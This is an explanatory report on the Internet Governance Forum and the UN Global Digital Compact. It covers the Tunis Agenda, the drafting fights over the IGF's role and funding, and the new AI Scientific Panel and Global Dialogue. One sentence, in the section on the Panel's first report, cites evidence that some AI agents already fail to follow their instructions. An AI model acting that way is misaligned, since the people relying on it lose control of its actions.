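# The Internet Governance Forum and the UN Global Digital Compact

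## What the IGF and the Global Digital Compact are

The Internet Governance Forum (IGF) is an open United Nations forum where governments, companies, civil society groups and engineers have met every year since 2006 to discuss internet policy. It takes no binding decisions. The Global Digital Compact (the Compact) is a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation that the UN's member states adopted in September 2024. It covers subjects from internet connections for schools to artificial intelligence, including internet governance, which the IGF had been discussing for eighteen years. The Compact's effect on the IGF depends largely on how the two came about, who controls them and what either can make anyone do.

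### The Internet Governance Forum

The IGF began as a way to work around a disagreement among governments. At the first half of the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), a UN conference on digital technology and development held in Geneva in December 2003, governments struggled to define "internet governance" or agree on who was responsible for it. The UN Secretary-General set up a working group to study the matter. At the second half of the summit, in Tunis in November 2005, governments endorsed much of the group's report in their closing document, the Tunis Agenda.

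The UN still uses the Tunis Agenda's working definition of internet governance. Under this definition, governments, the private sector and civil society, "in their respective roles", develop and apply the shared principles, norms, rules, decision-making procedures and programmes that shape how the internet evolves and how people use it. The definition extends beyond the technical work of assigning domain names and addresses to issues such as security and affordability.

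The definition's reference to respective roles leaves room for disagreement about who should make public policy. In the next paragraph of the Tunis Agenda, governments described policy authority over internet-related public issues as "the sovereign right of States". They gave the private sector a role in the technical and economic fields and civil society one "especially at community level". A government can therefore accept the definition and still hold that states alone should settle public policy, while a company or campaign group can read the same definition as entitling it to help make the rules. Neither side has had to give up its reading, and the UN General Assembly reaffirmed the definition in December 2025.

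In the same document, governments asked the Secretary-General to convene the IGF. Its mandate has twelve items, most of which use mild verbs such as discuss, facilitate, advise and publish. One item goes a little further, allowing the forum to identify emerging issues and, "where appropriate, make recommendations". But governments specified that the IGF would have no oversight function, would replace no existing organisation and would stay out of the technical running of the internet. The IGF says it adopts no resolutions and creates no treaties. The General Assembly extended the mandate by five years in 2010 and by ten in 2015, and made the forum permanent in December 2025.

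The yearly meeting normally lasts a week, moves from country to country and is free to attend, in person or online. Anyone in the community can propose a workshop. International organisations present their work in open forums, and ministers, parliamentarians and young people have their own tracks. Each meeting produces a chair's summary and, since 2017, a set of "IGF Messages" that condense the main points of the sessions. The 2025 meeting in Lillestrøm, Norway, had more than 9,000 participants and over 260 sessions, according to the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2025 Progress Report* (2026). APC (2026), a civil society network, has announced that the next meeting will take place in Nairobi and online from 14 to 18 December 2026.

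The UN calls the work done between meetings "intersessional". Dynamic coalitions are self-organised groups that each follow a single subject, such as child safety online, for years at a time; 32 were active in February 2026. Best practice forums collect experience on practical problems; spam was an early one. Policy networks bring experts together on broader questions, recently including artificial intelligence and the risk that the internet will fragment.

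The Secretary-General appoints the two bodies that steer the forum. The Multistakeholder Advisory Group has 40 members from governments, business, civil society, academia and the technical community, which consists of the engineers and organisations that run or standardise the internet's shared systems. It advises on the programme and organises the main sessions. The Leadership Panel, created in 2022, has ten appointed members and five who sit on it because of another office they hold. It raises the forum's profile and takes its ideas to bodies that can act on them. In 2025 its chair was Vint Cerf, one of the internet's original designers, and its vice-chair was the journalist Maria Ressa. A small secretariat in Geneva supports both bodies and answers to the UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs.

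The IGF also has national and regional initiatives (NRIs), which are national, regional and youth forums that follow its model and principles but organise themselves. The secretariat recognised more than 178 of them in February 2026, and according to the General Assembly they reach a majority of member states. They give the IGF a presence in many capitals that a small office in Geneva could not build on its own.

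The influence of the IGF's discussions is hard to establish. The IGF has no power to make decisions, but says it "informs and inspires" those who do. Afnic, the French domain-name registry, values it as a place for informal understanding where no single actor can claim pre-eminence. Both assessments come from insiders, and in April 2026, twenty years after the first meeting, a UN expert group was still recommending that the forum develop metrics to assess its effectiveness and impact (Internet Governance Forum, 2026).

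The Internet Governance Forum's most obvious weakness is its funding. The UN set up the secretariat to run on voluntary contributions rather than the UN's regular budget, and the forum tells prospective donors that it cannot deliver its mandate without them. The host government pays most of the cost of each yearly meeting. Everything else is paid for from a trust fund with erratic income. The forum's donor list shows contributions of about $949,000 in 2010, $191,000 in 2011 and $1.25 million in 2012. Finland and the European Commission have given the most since 2006, around $2.7 million and $2.6 million. ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system, comes next with $1.6 million. Google and Microsoft have given $150,000 each in twenty years.

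The forum's finances in 2025 were comfortable by these standards. The United Nations' *Interim Statement of Income and Expenditure* (2026) for the project shows $2.42 million in contributions, $1.90 million in spending and $3.25 million available at the end of the year. Now that the forum is permanent, it may receive some regular UN money, but the experts who met in April 2026 expected donors to keep covering most of the cost of staff, premises and activities. With no powers and little guaranteed income, the forum is vulnerable to competitors and depends on ministers, companies and donors continuing to find it worthwhile.

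### Who speaks, who drafts and who decides

A process is multistakeholder when governments, business, civil society, academia and the technical community all take part. It is multilateral when only governments negotiate and decide. Governments described the IGF as both in the Tunis Agenda, so supporters of each approach could find their preferred term in the text.

A student and a minister can register for the IGF on the same terms, and both can speak. The advisory group, in which governments are one of several constituencies, shapes the programme. The IGF Messages draw on reports from individual sessions, and delegations do not negotiate them line by line. The meeting ends without a vote because there are no decisions to adopt.

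The Compact took shape differently, through a General Assembly process that Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact* tracks. Two ambassadors led the work as co-facilitators, from Rwanda and Sweden at first and from Sweden and Zambia after October 2023. Companies, academics and campaigners could send in written comments and speak at consultations. In 2024 the co-facilitators heard member states on 29 February and the other stakeholders separately on 1 March. They published a first full draft on 1 April, and from 5 April governments negotiated over it in a series of readings at UN headquarters in New York. The decision belonged to the 193 member states, so an outside organisation that wanted a sentence changed had to persuade the co-facilitators or a friendly government to take it up.

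Non-state groups can address the Assembly. *Afternoon session*, Digital Watch's record of the Assembly's WSIS meeting in December 2025, lists the Internet Society and the advocacy group IT for Change among the speakers. All the speakers who explained a vote or a position on the text were states, including India, Saudi Arabia and the United States.

Some governments have wanted more of the second kind of process ever since Tunis, and their case rests largely on the phrase "enhanced cooperation". In the Tunis Agenda, governments recognised a need for such cooperation so that they could, "on an equal footing", carry out their responsibilities in international public policy on the internet, excluding day-to-day technical matters. The Secretary-General was to start the process by the end of March 2006, with all stakeholders involved. It was to produce principles on how the world manages critical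 internet resources, but the governments did not specify where it would take place.

According to BTW Media, the ambiguity of "enhanced cooperation" allowed states that disagreed to accept the same wording. States that wanted a stronger multilateral role could treat the phrase as a promise of a new institution. Those that preferred the existing organisations could read it as a call for those organisations to work together better. The General Assembly later asked for a working group to recommend how to put enhanced cooperation into effect. In December 2025 the Assembly recalled the group's work and repeated the phrase without defining it. Governments had also left it undefined a year earlier in the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact*, where they reaffirmed that internet governance should follow the Geneva and Tunis outcomes, "including in relation to enhanced cooperation".

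The wording matters for the IGF because the forum was the part of the Tunis settlement that was created straight away. A government that regards enhanced cooperation as an unfulfilled commitment sees the IGF as at best half of what states agreed in 2005, and a new agreement among governments as a chance to secure the rest.

### The Global Digital Compact

The Compact's history starts with a plan to enlarge the IGF. In July 2018 the Secretary-General appointed a High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation, whose June 2019 report outlined three possible designs for governing digital technology. One of them, "IGF Plus", would have added parts to the forum, including a policy incubator and a help desk. In his *Roadmap for Digital Cooperation* of June 2020, the Secretary-General saw momentum behind that design and backed a high-level body for the forum, much like the Leadership Panel that followed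 in 2022.

In *Our Common Agenda*, a 2021 report on the future of international cooperation, the Secretary-General told the IGF to "adapt, innovate and reform" and proposed a separate Global Digital Compact with shared principles for the digital future. He wanted the UN, governments, companies and civil society to agree on it together. In May 2023 he also proposed a yearly Digital Cooperation Forum to follow up on the compact, which alarmed many of the IGF's supporters. By then the General Assembly had taken over the process, and the multistakeholder proposal became a negotiation among states.

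The Compact is an annex to the UN General Assembly's *The Pact for the Future* (2024), resolution 79/1. The Assembly adopted the whole package without a vote on 22 September 2024, after Russia, Iran, North Korea, Syria and others proposed a last-minute amendment on non-intervention in national affairs and the primacy of intergovernmental deliberation. According to the United Nations (2024), the amendment would have played down the role of civil society and business. The Republic of Congo, speaking for Africa's 54 states, moved that the Assembly take no action on it, and 143 countries supported the motion, according to ABC News' *At the UN, world leaders try to lay out a vision*. DW reported that Russia then distanced itself from the consensus. Although the dispute concerned the Pact as a whole, it was also a heavy defeat for a strong form of the multilateral argument before the full membership.

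The text has five objectives:

1. Close the digital divides between and within countries. Governments promised, among other things, to find new ways of paying for connections for the 2.6 billion people still offline.
2. Widen access to the digital economy, for instance for small firms in developing countries.
3. Foster an open, safe and secure digital space that respects human rights. This heading covers online abuse and disinformation, and it is also where internet governance and the IGF appear.
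4. Improve the governance of data. Governments asked a UN commission to set up a working group on the subject.
5. Strengthen the international governance of artificial intelligence, chiefly through a new scientific panel and a global dialogue.

Many of the commitments have a deadline of 2030. Those on internet governance and on the two AI bodies have none.

The Global Digital Compact applies only "in the non-military domain", a limit that governments wrote into its opening paragraphs. Its AI provisions therefore do not cover weapons or other military uses, even if the underlying technology is the same.

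"Non-binding" means that the Compact is a political promise and creates no new legal duty. For example, governments explicitly committed to refrain from internet shutdowns. If a government cuts off the internet in the week of an election, it breaks that commitment, but no court can hear a case under the Compact and no UN body can penalize the breach. The government can even point to the text, in which states undertook to carry out the Compact while "respecting national policies and priorities". However, the Compact does not release a government from other law, including any human rights treaty it has ratified.

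The remaining pressure on governments is political. Other governments and campaigners can remind a government of its promise, and the Secretary-General must write a progress report for a high-level review during the General Assembly session that opens in September 2027. The first draft, of April 2024, provided for a review every two years, starting with the session that opened in 2025, but the final text provides for only one meeting. Companies and civil society groups had no vote on the Compact but may endorse it voluntarily.

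## The fear that the Compact would sideline the IGF, and the wording finally agreed

Many of the IGF's supporters warned in 2023 and 2024 that the Compact would sideline the forum, but they had different harms in mind. The UN could set up a new yearly forum and let the IGF lapse. The IGF could go on meeting while another body decided what became of its work. It could lose subject matter if governments took newer topics such as AI and data elsewhere and left it with the internet in a narrow sense. With more meetings to cover, ministers, donors and campaigners could also give the IGF less money and attention, and ministers could stop coming even if it kept its name, mandate and yearly meeting.

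### The proposed Digital Cooperation Forum

The warnings grew louder in May 2023, when the Secretary-General set out his plans in a policy brief, *A Global Digital Compact* (United Nations, 2023). He complained of "fragmented and irregular policy discussions" on digital matters and of duplicated effort. As a remedy, he suggested that governments ask him, when adopting the Compact, to convene an annual Digital Cooperation Forum.

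The new forum would mainly review what governments, companies and others had done to meet the Compact's commitments. Participants would also compare experience, look for gaps in governance and point out priorities. The UN Secretariat would give them a yearly report to work from, based partly on online contributions from any stakeholder. The Secretary-General wanted participants to use maps, graphics and policy notes to show where progress was being made or lacking, rather than negotiate outcomes.

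He called the design "hub-and-spoke". The new forum would be the hub, helping existing bodies communicate and align their work. Those bodies, including the IGF, would be the spokes and would keep working on their own subjects. If an IGF group had produced advice on spam, for instance, the IGF's Leadership Panel could have passed it on to the people following up the Compact.

A "tripartite" advisory group, with new members every two years, would help to prepare the agenda. The Secretary-General used the word loosely, listing governments, the private sector and civil society as participants in the forum, but state, non-state and UN participants for the advisory group.

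### The objections and the replies

The proposed forum looked much like the IGF, since both would meet yearly at the Secretary-General's invitation to discuss digital policy without negotiating anything. ICANN's government engagement staff pointed out that he already convened the IGF, that there had been strong support for keeping it, and that the idea of a second forum had received little discussion. auDA, which manages Australia's .au domain, argued in *The Global Digital Compact* (2023) that the IGF could do much of the proposed work if governments and others gave it the resources and took part. The Freedom Online Coalition is a group of governments that promote human rights online. Its outside advisers, the FOC Advisory Network, said in *FOC-AN Proactive Advice* (2023) that it was unclear whether the new forum would replace the IGF, and asked what value there would be in replacing it.

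The Secretary-General had partly answered these concerns in the brief itself. He wrote that the IGF, ICANN and the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, would continue to support the Compact's aims on internet governance, so a plan to close the IGF seems unlikely. But the hub-and-spoke design made it more plausible that the IGF would become subordinate and lose some of its subject matter. As a spoke, it would not control the hub, and the Secretary-General named international data and AI governance as gaps that the new arrangement could help to fill. The IGF would have kept internet governance, while AI was discussed elsewhere. According to auDA, a separate UN advisory board had also suggested that a new global commission might integrate the work of both forums.

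auDA accepted part of the Secretary-General's diagnosis. It conceded that the IGF's working methods "do not aim to drive policy convergence" and that the forum needed to do better at engaging governments, businesses and less-developed countries. Anyone who wants national rules to converge therefore has some reason to look beyond the IGF. It is doubtful that the Digital Cooperation Forum would have done better, since its participants would not have negotiated either. Correa, Danish and colleagues (2023), in *The Global Digital Compact*, a paper for the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, warned that without concrete targets and a clearer mandate it could reproduce the "limited effectiveness" of forums such as the IGF. They were no admirers of the IGF, so this was not a defence of the incumbent.

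A second objection was about who would be in charge. The Secretary-General thought that member states should drive the global framework, although he called the involvement of companies and civil society essential. auDA feared that internet governance would end up "hidden in the inter-governmental politics of state-to-state processes". The FOC Advisory Network exaggerated when it claimed that the brief treated the multistakeholder model as nonexistent. The Secretary-General repeatedly called for multistakeholder cooperation and proposed that all stakeholders commit to it.

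The advisers' argument about the setting was better supported. They wrote that delegations in New York tend to consist of generalist diplomats who have little experience of the multistakeholder model and work in a highly politicised environment. The consultations of spring 2023 gave them an example. The organisers had cut the thematic sessions from six hours to three, and civil society groups complained that states, UN agencies and companies got preference. The Secretary-General had also published his brief before anyone had analysed the contributions, which made it look as though he had set the agenda on his own.

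Some campaigners wanted governments to have more authority. In its *Submission of Inputs for the Global Digital Compact*, the Global Digital Justice Forum, a coalition that includes trade unions, development organisations and digital rights groups, urged governments to reject the "equal footing" model. Companies take part as the equals of states under this model, which the coalition believed had entrenched corporate power. It wanted a framework that recognised governments' legitimate role in digital policy and gave social movements a strong role. Correa and colleagues likewise argued for a state-led process, with rules on conflicts of interest to limit lobbying. They wrote that, from the perspective of most developing countries, the multistakeholder model amplifies the influence of private actors, though they admitted that those countries disagree widely about how to govern the internet.

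This argument is strongest where companies help make decisions. Nobody votes at the IGF, so equal standing there gives a company only the chance to speak. A company can still use the forum to shape opinion, and one with a large travel budget can presumably do so more easily than a small campaign group. The IGF's defenders also had their own interests, since ICANN and auDA run parts of the system they were defending.

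The word "tripartite" caused a separate dispute. On 19 June 2023 the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology, Amandeep Gill, told a European internet governance meeting that it covered governments, the private sector and civil society, and he placed the technical community within civil society. The heads of ICANN and of two regional registries that distribute internet addresses objected. Costerton, Wilson and Curran (2023) wrote in *The Global Digital Compact* that the technical community "is not part of civil society and it has never been", because its members are responsible for running the network day to day. The IGF's advisory group has members from the technical community, who might have had to compete with charities for places in a three-part group.

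The documents that Costerton and colleagues cited only partly support their argument. In the text that concluded the ten-year WSIS review in 2015, governments listed the technical community separately from civil society. But in the 2005 Tunis Agenda, they recognised the contribution of the academic and technical communities "within those stakeholder groups", referring to a list that included business and civil society. Gill's description therefore departed less from the Tunis Agenda than his critics suggested. The FOC Advisory Network argued more convincingly that the technical community is itself mixed, so it makes little sense to classify all of it as civil society.

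The concern about resources applied whatever anyone's motives, because the IGF relied on voluntary contributions and new institutions would also need money and staff. Komaitis (2024), in *The GDC zero draft*, counted five new bodies, funds and processes in the first full draft of the Compact: a human rights advisory service, a process led by the UN's commission on science and technology, a scientific panel on AI, a $100 million AI fund and a coordinating office. He expected few countries to be willing or able to pay for them, and thought they would stretch civil society groups that already struggled to keep up.

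The Secretary-General had anticipated some of this in the 2023 brief, where he suggested a trust fund that could pay for fellowships and for civil society groups to take part. Such a fund might have helped small organisations attend, but it could also have become another UN request for money from the IGF's donors. Komaitis did not estimate what the IGF itself could lose, so his argument rests on the general scarcity of time and money.

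### From the zero draft to the final text

By April 2024 the Digital Cooperation Forum had dropped out of the plans. It was not among the five new elements that Komaitis counted in the "zero draft" (the first full text in a UN negotiation), and governments never created it. The high-level review of the Compact remained.

Komaitis found little to object to in the draft Compact's section on internet governance, but he criticised its omissions. The co-facilitators had recognised the IGF but given it no specific role in carrying out the Compact. They had also promised a "universal, free and secure" internet, leaving out the usual words "open", "global" and "interoperable". Those words describe a single decentralised network, and Komaitis noted that countries such as China, which favour state-controlled internets, traditionally object to them.

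The wording changed several times over the following months.

| Version (2024) | Description of the IGF | Funding for the IGF | Yearly IGF policy track on the Compact | High-level review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 1 April | "Key" platform | No mention | None | Every two years, from the session opening in 2025 |
| First revision, 15 May | "Central forum" | "Financial support" | Invitation to establish one | Once, in the session opening in 2026 |
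| Second revision, 26 June | "Central role" | "Financial support" | Invitation to establish one | Once, in the session opening in 2027 |
| Third revision, 11 July | "Primary" platform | "Voluntary funding" | Invitation to consider one, in the context of the 2025 WSIS review | Once, in the session opening in 2027 |
| Final text, 22 September | "Primary" platform | "Voluntary funding", linked to participation from developing countries | None | Once, in the session opening in 2027 |

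The May revision addressed much of Komaitis's criticism. The co-facilitators restored "open, global, interoperable" to the commitments, added financial support and invited the IGF to set up a yearly policy discussion track. The track would have let all stakeholders contribute to carrying out the Compact and given the IGF a specific task each year. The co-facilitators also replaced the review every two years with a single meeting. This helped the IGF because a regular high-level meeting on digital policy would have been the closest equivalent to the abandoned Digital Cooperation Forum.

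Digital Watch's *Second revision of the Global Digital Compact made available* (2024) describes the June text as lighter in some places and stronger in others. In that text, the co-facilitators made a new concession to governments that wanted a larger role for states by reaffirming "multilateral and multistakeholder approaches" to internet governance. They removed the phrase in July.

The third revision, the United Nations' *GDC Rev 3* (2024), went out under the "silence procedure", which treats a text as agreed unless a government objects before a deadline. If one does, only the disputed passages reopen. The Internet Society, which promotes an open internet, reviewed the revision paragraph by paragraph in its *Global Digital Compact Rev.3 Matrix* (2024) and approved of most of the language on internet governance. It wanted "financial support" restored in place of "voluntary funding", as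 a stronger commitment to the IGF's finances and secretariat. It also proposed deleting the new UN office and the separate high-level review, arguing that existing bodies, including the IGF, could do the work.

Governments broke the silence procedure in July. On 19 August the chairs of the IGF's two steering bodies, Vint Cerf and Carol Roach, wrote to the co-facilitators on its behalf. They welcomed the yearly track, asked that nobody weaken it, and warned against a parallel set of UN digital processes with no link to WSIS. Three days later, other organisations had their first hearing since May. *Global Digital Compact revision 4* (2024), by DNSRF, a research group that studies the domain name system, describes the hearing as a string of two-minute statements with no real debate.

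The fourth revision, which appeared on 28 August, dropped the yearly track and instead invited the 2025 WSIS review to identify how the IGF and related forums could support the Compact. Alexander (2024), a former US official, told a mailing list of internet governance specialists that the text kept the "2005 status quo" on internet governance, which she thought a pity given the IGF's funding problem. The internet governance scholar Wolfgang Kleinwächter replied that it was "status quo" for the IGF in Geneva and "status quo plus" for a new Compact process in New York. Another participant, Chris Buckridge, had mixed feelings about losing the track but thought the change was probably a positive acknowledgement of the work under WSIS.

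Byron Holland, head of the Canadian domain registry CIRA, wrote in CircleID's *What the Global Digital Compact Taught Us About Future Internet Governance Debates* that certain states, which he did not name, put considerable effort into diluting references to the IGF. He said they often held back their positions until the last minute and wore down the forum's supporters. Russia and members of the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries, broke the silence on the fourth revision too. Kleinwächter reported in DENIC's *Current Happenings in the Internet Governance Context in August 2024* (2024) that they mainly criticised the references to human rights and the condemnation of internet shutdowns, so the IGF does not seem to have been the main obstacle at the end.

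### What paragraphs 27 to 29 commit governments to

The day after adoption, Miloshevic circulated the agreed paragraphs to European network operators in *Global Digital Compact update*. Paragraph 27 opens with the strongest sentence for the IGF's supporters: internet governance "must continue to be global and multi-stakeholder in nature". In July the co-facilitators had written only that it must remain global, with the full involvement of the various groups. The DNSRF regarded "continue to be" as slightly weaker than "remain", but adding "multi-stakeholder" seems more important. Governments also listed the technical community separately from civil society, as the engineers had argued they should in 2023.

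In the rest of paragraph 27, governments reaffirmed that internet governance should follow the outcomes of the Geneva and Tunis summits, "including in relation to enhanced cooperation". Some states read that disputed phrase as promising them a larger role. Holland wrote that many governments had strongly opposed including it. The DNSRF worried that it would again allow other bodies and processes, either to monitor the Compact or to reshape the IGF. A government that wants such a body can now cite the Compact as a recent text in support, although the phrase itself does not create one.

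In paragraph 28, governments "acknowledge the importance" of the IGF as the primary multistakeholder platform for discussing internet governance. The July text had them "reaffirm the role" of the IGF. The change weakened the endorsement, since reaffirming renews an earlier commitment and acknowledging is closer to accepting a fact. Paul (2024), comparing the two versions on the same mailing list, considered it a tolerable compromise because governments had moved "reaffirm" to the Tunis outcomes, and the Tunis Agenda had created the IGF. That is a fair reading, but the Tunis Agenda is also the source of enhanced cooperation, so governments renewed both parts of the old bargain, the IGF and enhanced cooperation, by reaffirming it.

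The agreed paragraph calls the IGF the "primary" place for multistakeholder discussion, which sounds stronger than "key" or "central" but leaves governments free to negotiate and decide elsewhere. It also describes the IGF's subject as internet governance. In their August letter, Cerf and Roach had claimed a wider field for the IGF, "Internet and digital governance issues", but governments did not adopt that description. The paragraph protects the IGF fairly well against being replaced, but much less well against losing subject matter.

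In paragraph 29, governments promised to promote an open and interoperable internet, support the IGF, cooperate against fragmentation of the internet and refrain from shutdowns. The final wording on shutdowns is firmer than the co-facilitators' August version because it omits an exception for restrictions that complied with national legislation and international law.

The promise to support the IGF includes efforts to bring in more participants from developing countries and "the provision of voluntary funding also to this end". The DNSRF thought this limited what new money would be for, though the word "also" may allow other uses. Governments named no sum or donor, and since the IGF's secretariat already ran on voluntary contributions, the clause mostly describes the existing arrangement. A government that gave nothing before September 2024 could continue to give nothing and still argue that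 it supported the forum in other ways.

### How the internet organisations judged the result

Most verdicts were milder than the warnings of 2023. Europe's national domain registries concluded in CENTR's *Global Digital Compact and IG* (2024) that the Compact, like many documents before it, reconfirmed the multistakeholder model, and they were pleased that its principles named the technical community. ICANN's *Key Takeaways from the U.N. Global Digital Compact Process* (2024) called the internet governance passages a positive development. Holland thought the technical community could live with them.

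Opinion within the Internet Society was less settled. When the fourth revision appeared, its partnerships director, Israel Rosas, told the specialists' mailing list that the text should be "good enough" for now. After the Compact was adopted, Gaballa (2024) was more critical in *Looking Beyond the Global Digital Compact*, a post on the society's website. She was disappointed by the "diminished language" on the multistakeholder approach and by the return of the term "enhanced cooperation", which has no universally recognised definition. She also found it unclear what each group was supposed to do to carry out the Compact.

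Both organisations objected more strongly to the process. CENTR complained that outsiders could give only short oral statements, with no discussion and no written summary. This made it hard to tell what the co-facilitators had done with the statements. Gaballa added that people outside government could not easily get the successive drafts. Holland was wary of the new UN office for coordinating digital policy, as well as uneasy about enhanced cooperation. He thought the office could undermine important parts of the IGF or make them redundant.

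## The Compact's AI provisions and the IGF's place beside them

The Compact deals with artificial intelligence separately from internet governance, under Objective 5 (paragraphs 50 to 63), which does not mention the IGF. The two bodies governments promised have since begun work, and one of them, a yearly discussion meeting, looks much like the IGF.

### What governments agreed

Objective 5 opens by calling for a "balanced, inclusive and risk-based approach" to governing AI. Risk-based rules are normally stricter for uses that could do more harm, so software that screens job applicants would face more checks than a spam filter. But the Compact does not rank risks or list uses that deserve stricter treatment, so each country can decide for itself what "risk-based" requires.

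The firmest promises are in paragraph 56, where governments committed to establish an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Scientific Panel) to assess the evidence on AI's impacts, risks and opportunities. They also committed to start a Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Global Dialogue) with "all relevant stakeholders". Elsewhere in the objective, they called on standards organisations to work together on compatible AI standards and promised to help developing countries obtain skills, data and computing power. They asked the Secretary-General for options for funding this help through voluntary contributions.

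The Compact's AI provisions do not restrict what anyone may build. Governments set no limit on how capable an AI system may be, and they created no licences, inspections or penalties.

The co-facilitators started with a wider subject than AI. In the UN zero draft of April 2024, the objective was to "govern emerging technologies, including Artificial Intelligence". In May they extended the Scientific Panel's remit to emerging technologies and turned the Dialogue into an "International Contact Group", according to Digital Watch's *Revised version of Global Digital Compact draft made available*. In June they reversed both changes and, as Digital Watch noted, dropped the idea that the Panel would help develop common definitions of AI and methods of assessing it. The objective's title included "emerging technologies" until the UN draft of 11 July, which kept only AI. The Compact therefore creates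 no new UN body for technologies such as quantum computing, and the IGF can take them up without a rival.

### Setting up the two bodies

Governments left the details to a further negotiation, which Costa Rica and Spain led from January 2025. Outside organisations had about as much access to it as they'd had to the Compact negotiations. The timetable in the UN's *AI Panel and Dialogue* shows three weeks for written submissions, one consultation in February and an information session in April, while member states went through the draft five times by 12 May.

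The hardest argument over the Panel was about how close governments should be to it. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI for the 134 countries of the Group of 77, describes the dispute in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. His bloc wanted a loose link through which governments could give the Panel administrative guidance, and a larger role in nominating its experts. Governments of the Global North opposed any channel for political influence. Protecting the Panel from large technology companies had much wider support.

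In May the co-facilitators proposed a compromise, which CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* summarises. A committee of twenty would appoint the experts. Member states would nominate ten of its members, whom a new "Plenary on AI" would elect, and the Secretary-General would choose the other ten. The June draft no longer included the committee. Under the final terms, the Secretary-General recommends forty people after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. Governments therefore have the final say on who sits on the Panel, but no role in running it. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and none may work for the UN. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest, whereas the June draft had only encouraged them to do so.

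The UN General Assembly set these terms in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), which it adopted without a vote on 26 August. The experts serve for three years in a personal capacity and write one summary report a year. It must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the experts can say that a safeguard fails but cannot tell governments to require a better one. The Secretary-General has to support both new bodies from existing resources, supplemented by voluntary contributions, so both depend on donors much as the IGF does.

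Byron Holland had worried that the UN's new digital office would undermine the IGF. Governments had doubts about the office too, at least on AI. Oweke writes that they were unwilling to make it the secretariat and turned instead to a UN interagency working group. He also calls the resolution vague, because governments could not agree on detailed operating principles and left the Panel's rules of procedure open.

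The consensus ended in February 2026, when the Assembly appointed the Secretary-General's forty candidates to the Panel by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegate called the Panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Michael Kratsios, a White House technology adviser, had told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. Neither new body has such control, so the American objection seems to be about what they might become. Two of the forty members are still from the United States, as many as from China or Germany.

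### The Panel's first report

The Panel first met in March 2026 and elected two co-chairs, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa. Ressa's role on the IGF's Leadership Panel gives the two institutions at least a personal connection.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found in its 1 July report that AI's capabilities are growing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. It cited one study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. More than a billion people use conversational AI every week. The panel found no scientific guarantee that AI agents, which plan and act with little supervision, will follow their instructions, and it pointed to growing evidence that some already do not. It also described an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which need proof before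 they act but may get it too late.

Much of the report is about who has power over AI. The United States accounts for 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China for 15 per cent, and companies in those two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. Most other states, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. The Panel concluded that access to AI tools does not by itself give a country any influence over how companies develop them. These findings support the Group of 77's emphasis on capacity-building, since a government that cannot examine a model has little to contribute to discussions of how to regulate it.

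Critics have questioned the Panel's framing and its independence. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objected that the experts define AI as machine systems that perceive, learn and act, without mentioning the people who design and train them. He feared that policies based on the report would have the same gap, although he acknowledged that the experts elsewhere trace harm mainly to decisions about design and deployment. Oweke questioned whether the Panel can be fully independent of the industry, because four of its forty members have their main job at a large American technology company. The disclosure rule makes such ties visible but does not remove them.

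### The Geneva Dialogue and where it met

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, co-chaired by El Salvador's and Estonia's ambassadors to the UN, Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar. It drew more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries, over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 organisations from outside government, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The IGF had three times as many participants in Norway a year earlier, but its supporters have long wanted government turnout on the scale of the Dialogue's.

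In the summary they published in September, the co-chairs saw emerging convergence in four areas, which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out. First, AI holds promise for development if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks. Second, divides in computing power, data and skills still determine which countries can develop and govern AI. Third, human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter at every stage of an AI system's life. Fourth, no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone. Few delegations could object to these points, but the co-chairs also wrote that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of AI governance, which are most of what a negotiation would have to settle.

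The second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, may produce a firmer outcome. Its co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must also hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance, which will feed into the high-level review of the Compact. Governments argued over this task until the end. In June 2025 the co-facilitators proposed a chapter on AI in the review, and then, in a later UN draft, a separate resolution. By 17 July they had changed this to a negotiated declaration that companies and other groups could endorse, as the fourth revision of the UN's *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025) shows. The final resolution dropped the declaration and replaced negotiations with consultations, but governments have never given the IGF a comparable task. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI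 to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) predicts that the consultations will set a precedent for what the Dialogue becomes.

In the Compact, governments placed the Dialogue "in the margins of existing relevant United Nations conferences and meetings". That wording did not exclude the IGF, which is a UN meeting. In the UN's *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), the co-facilitators, Costa Rica and Spain, referred to meetings in New York and Geneva without choosing any. Alexander noted when the zero draft came out in March 2025 that the direction so far was a new forum "not coinciding with the IGF". By June the co-facilitators had chosen two meetings to host the Dialogue, and governments kept both. The Dialogue would meet in Geneva in 2026, beside the AI for Good summit run by the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, and in New York in 2027, beside a UN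 forum on science, technology and innovation for development.

It is unclear whether anyone formally proposed the IGF as host. The IGF Policy Network on AI (2025) sent a submission to the consultation, but the February paper, the June and July drafts and the resolution do not mention the IGF as a possible host or give a reason for passing it over.

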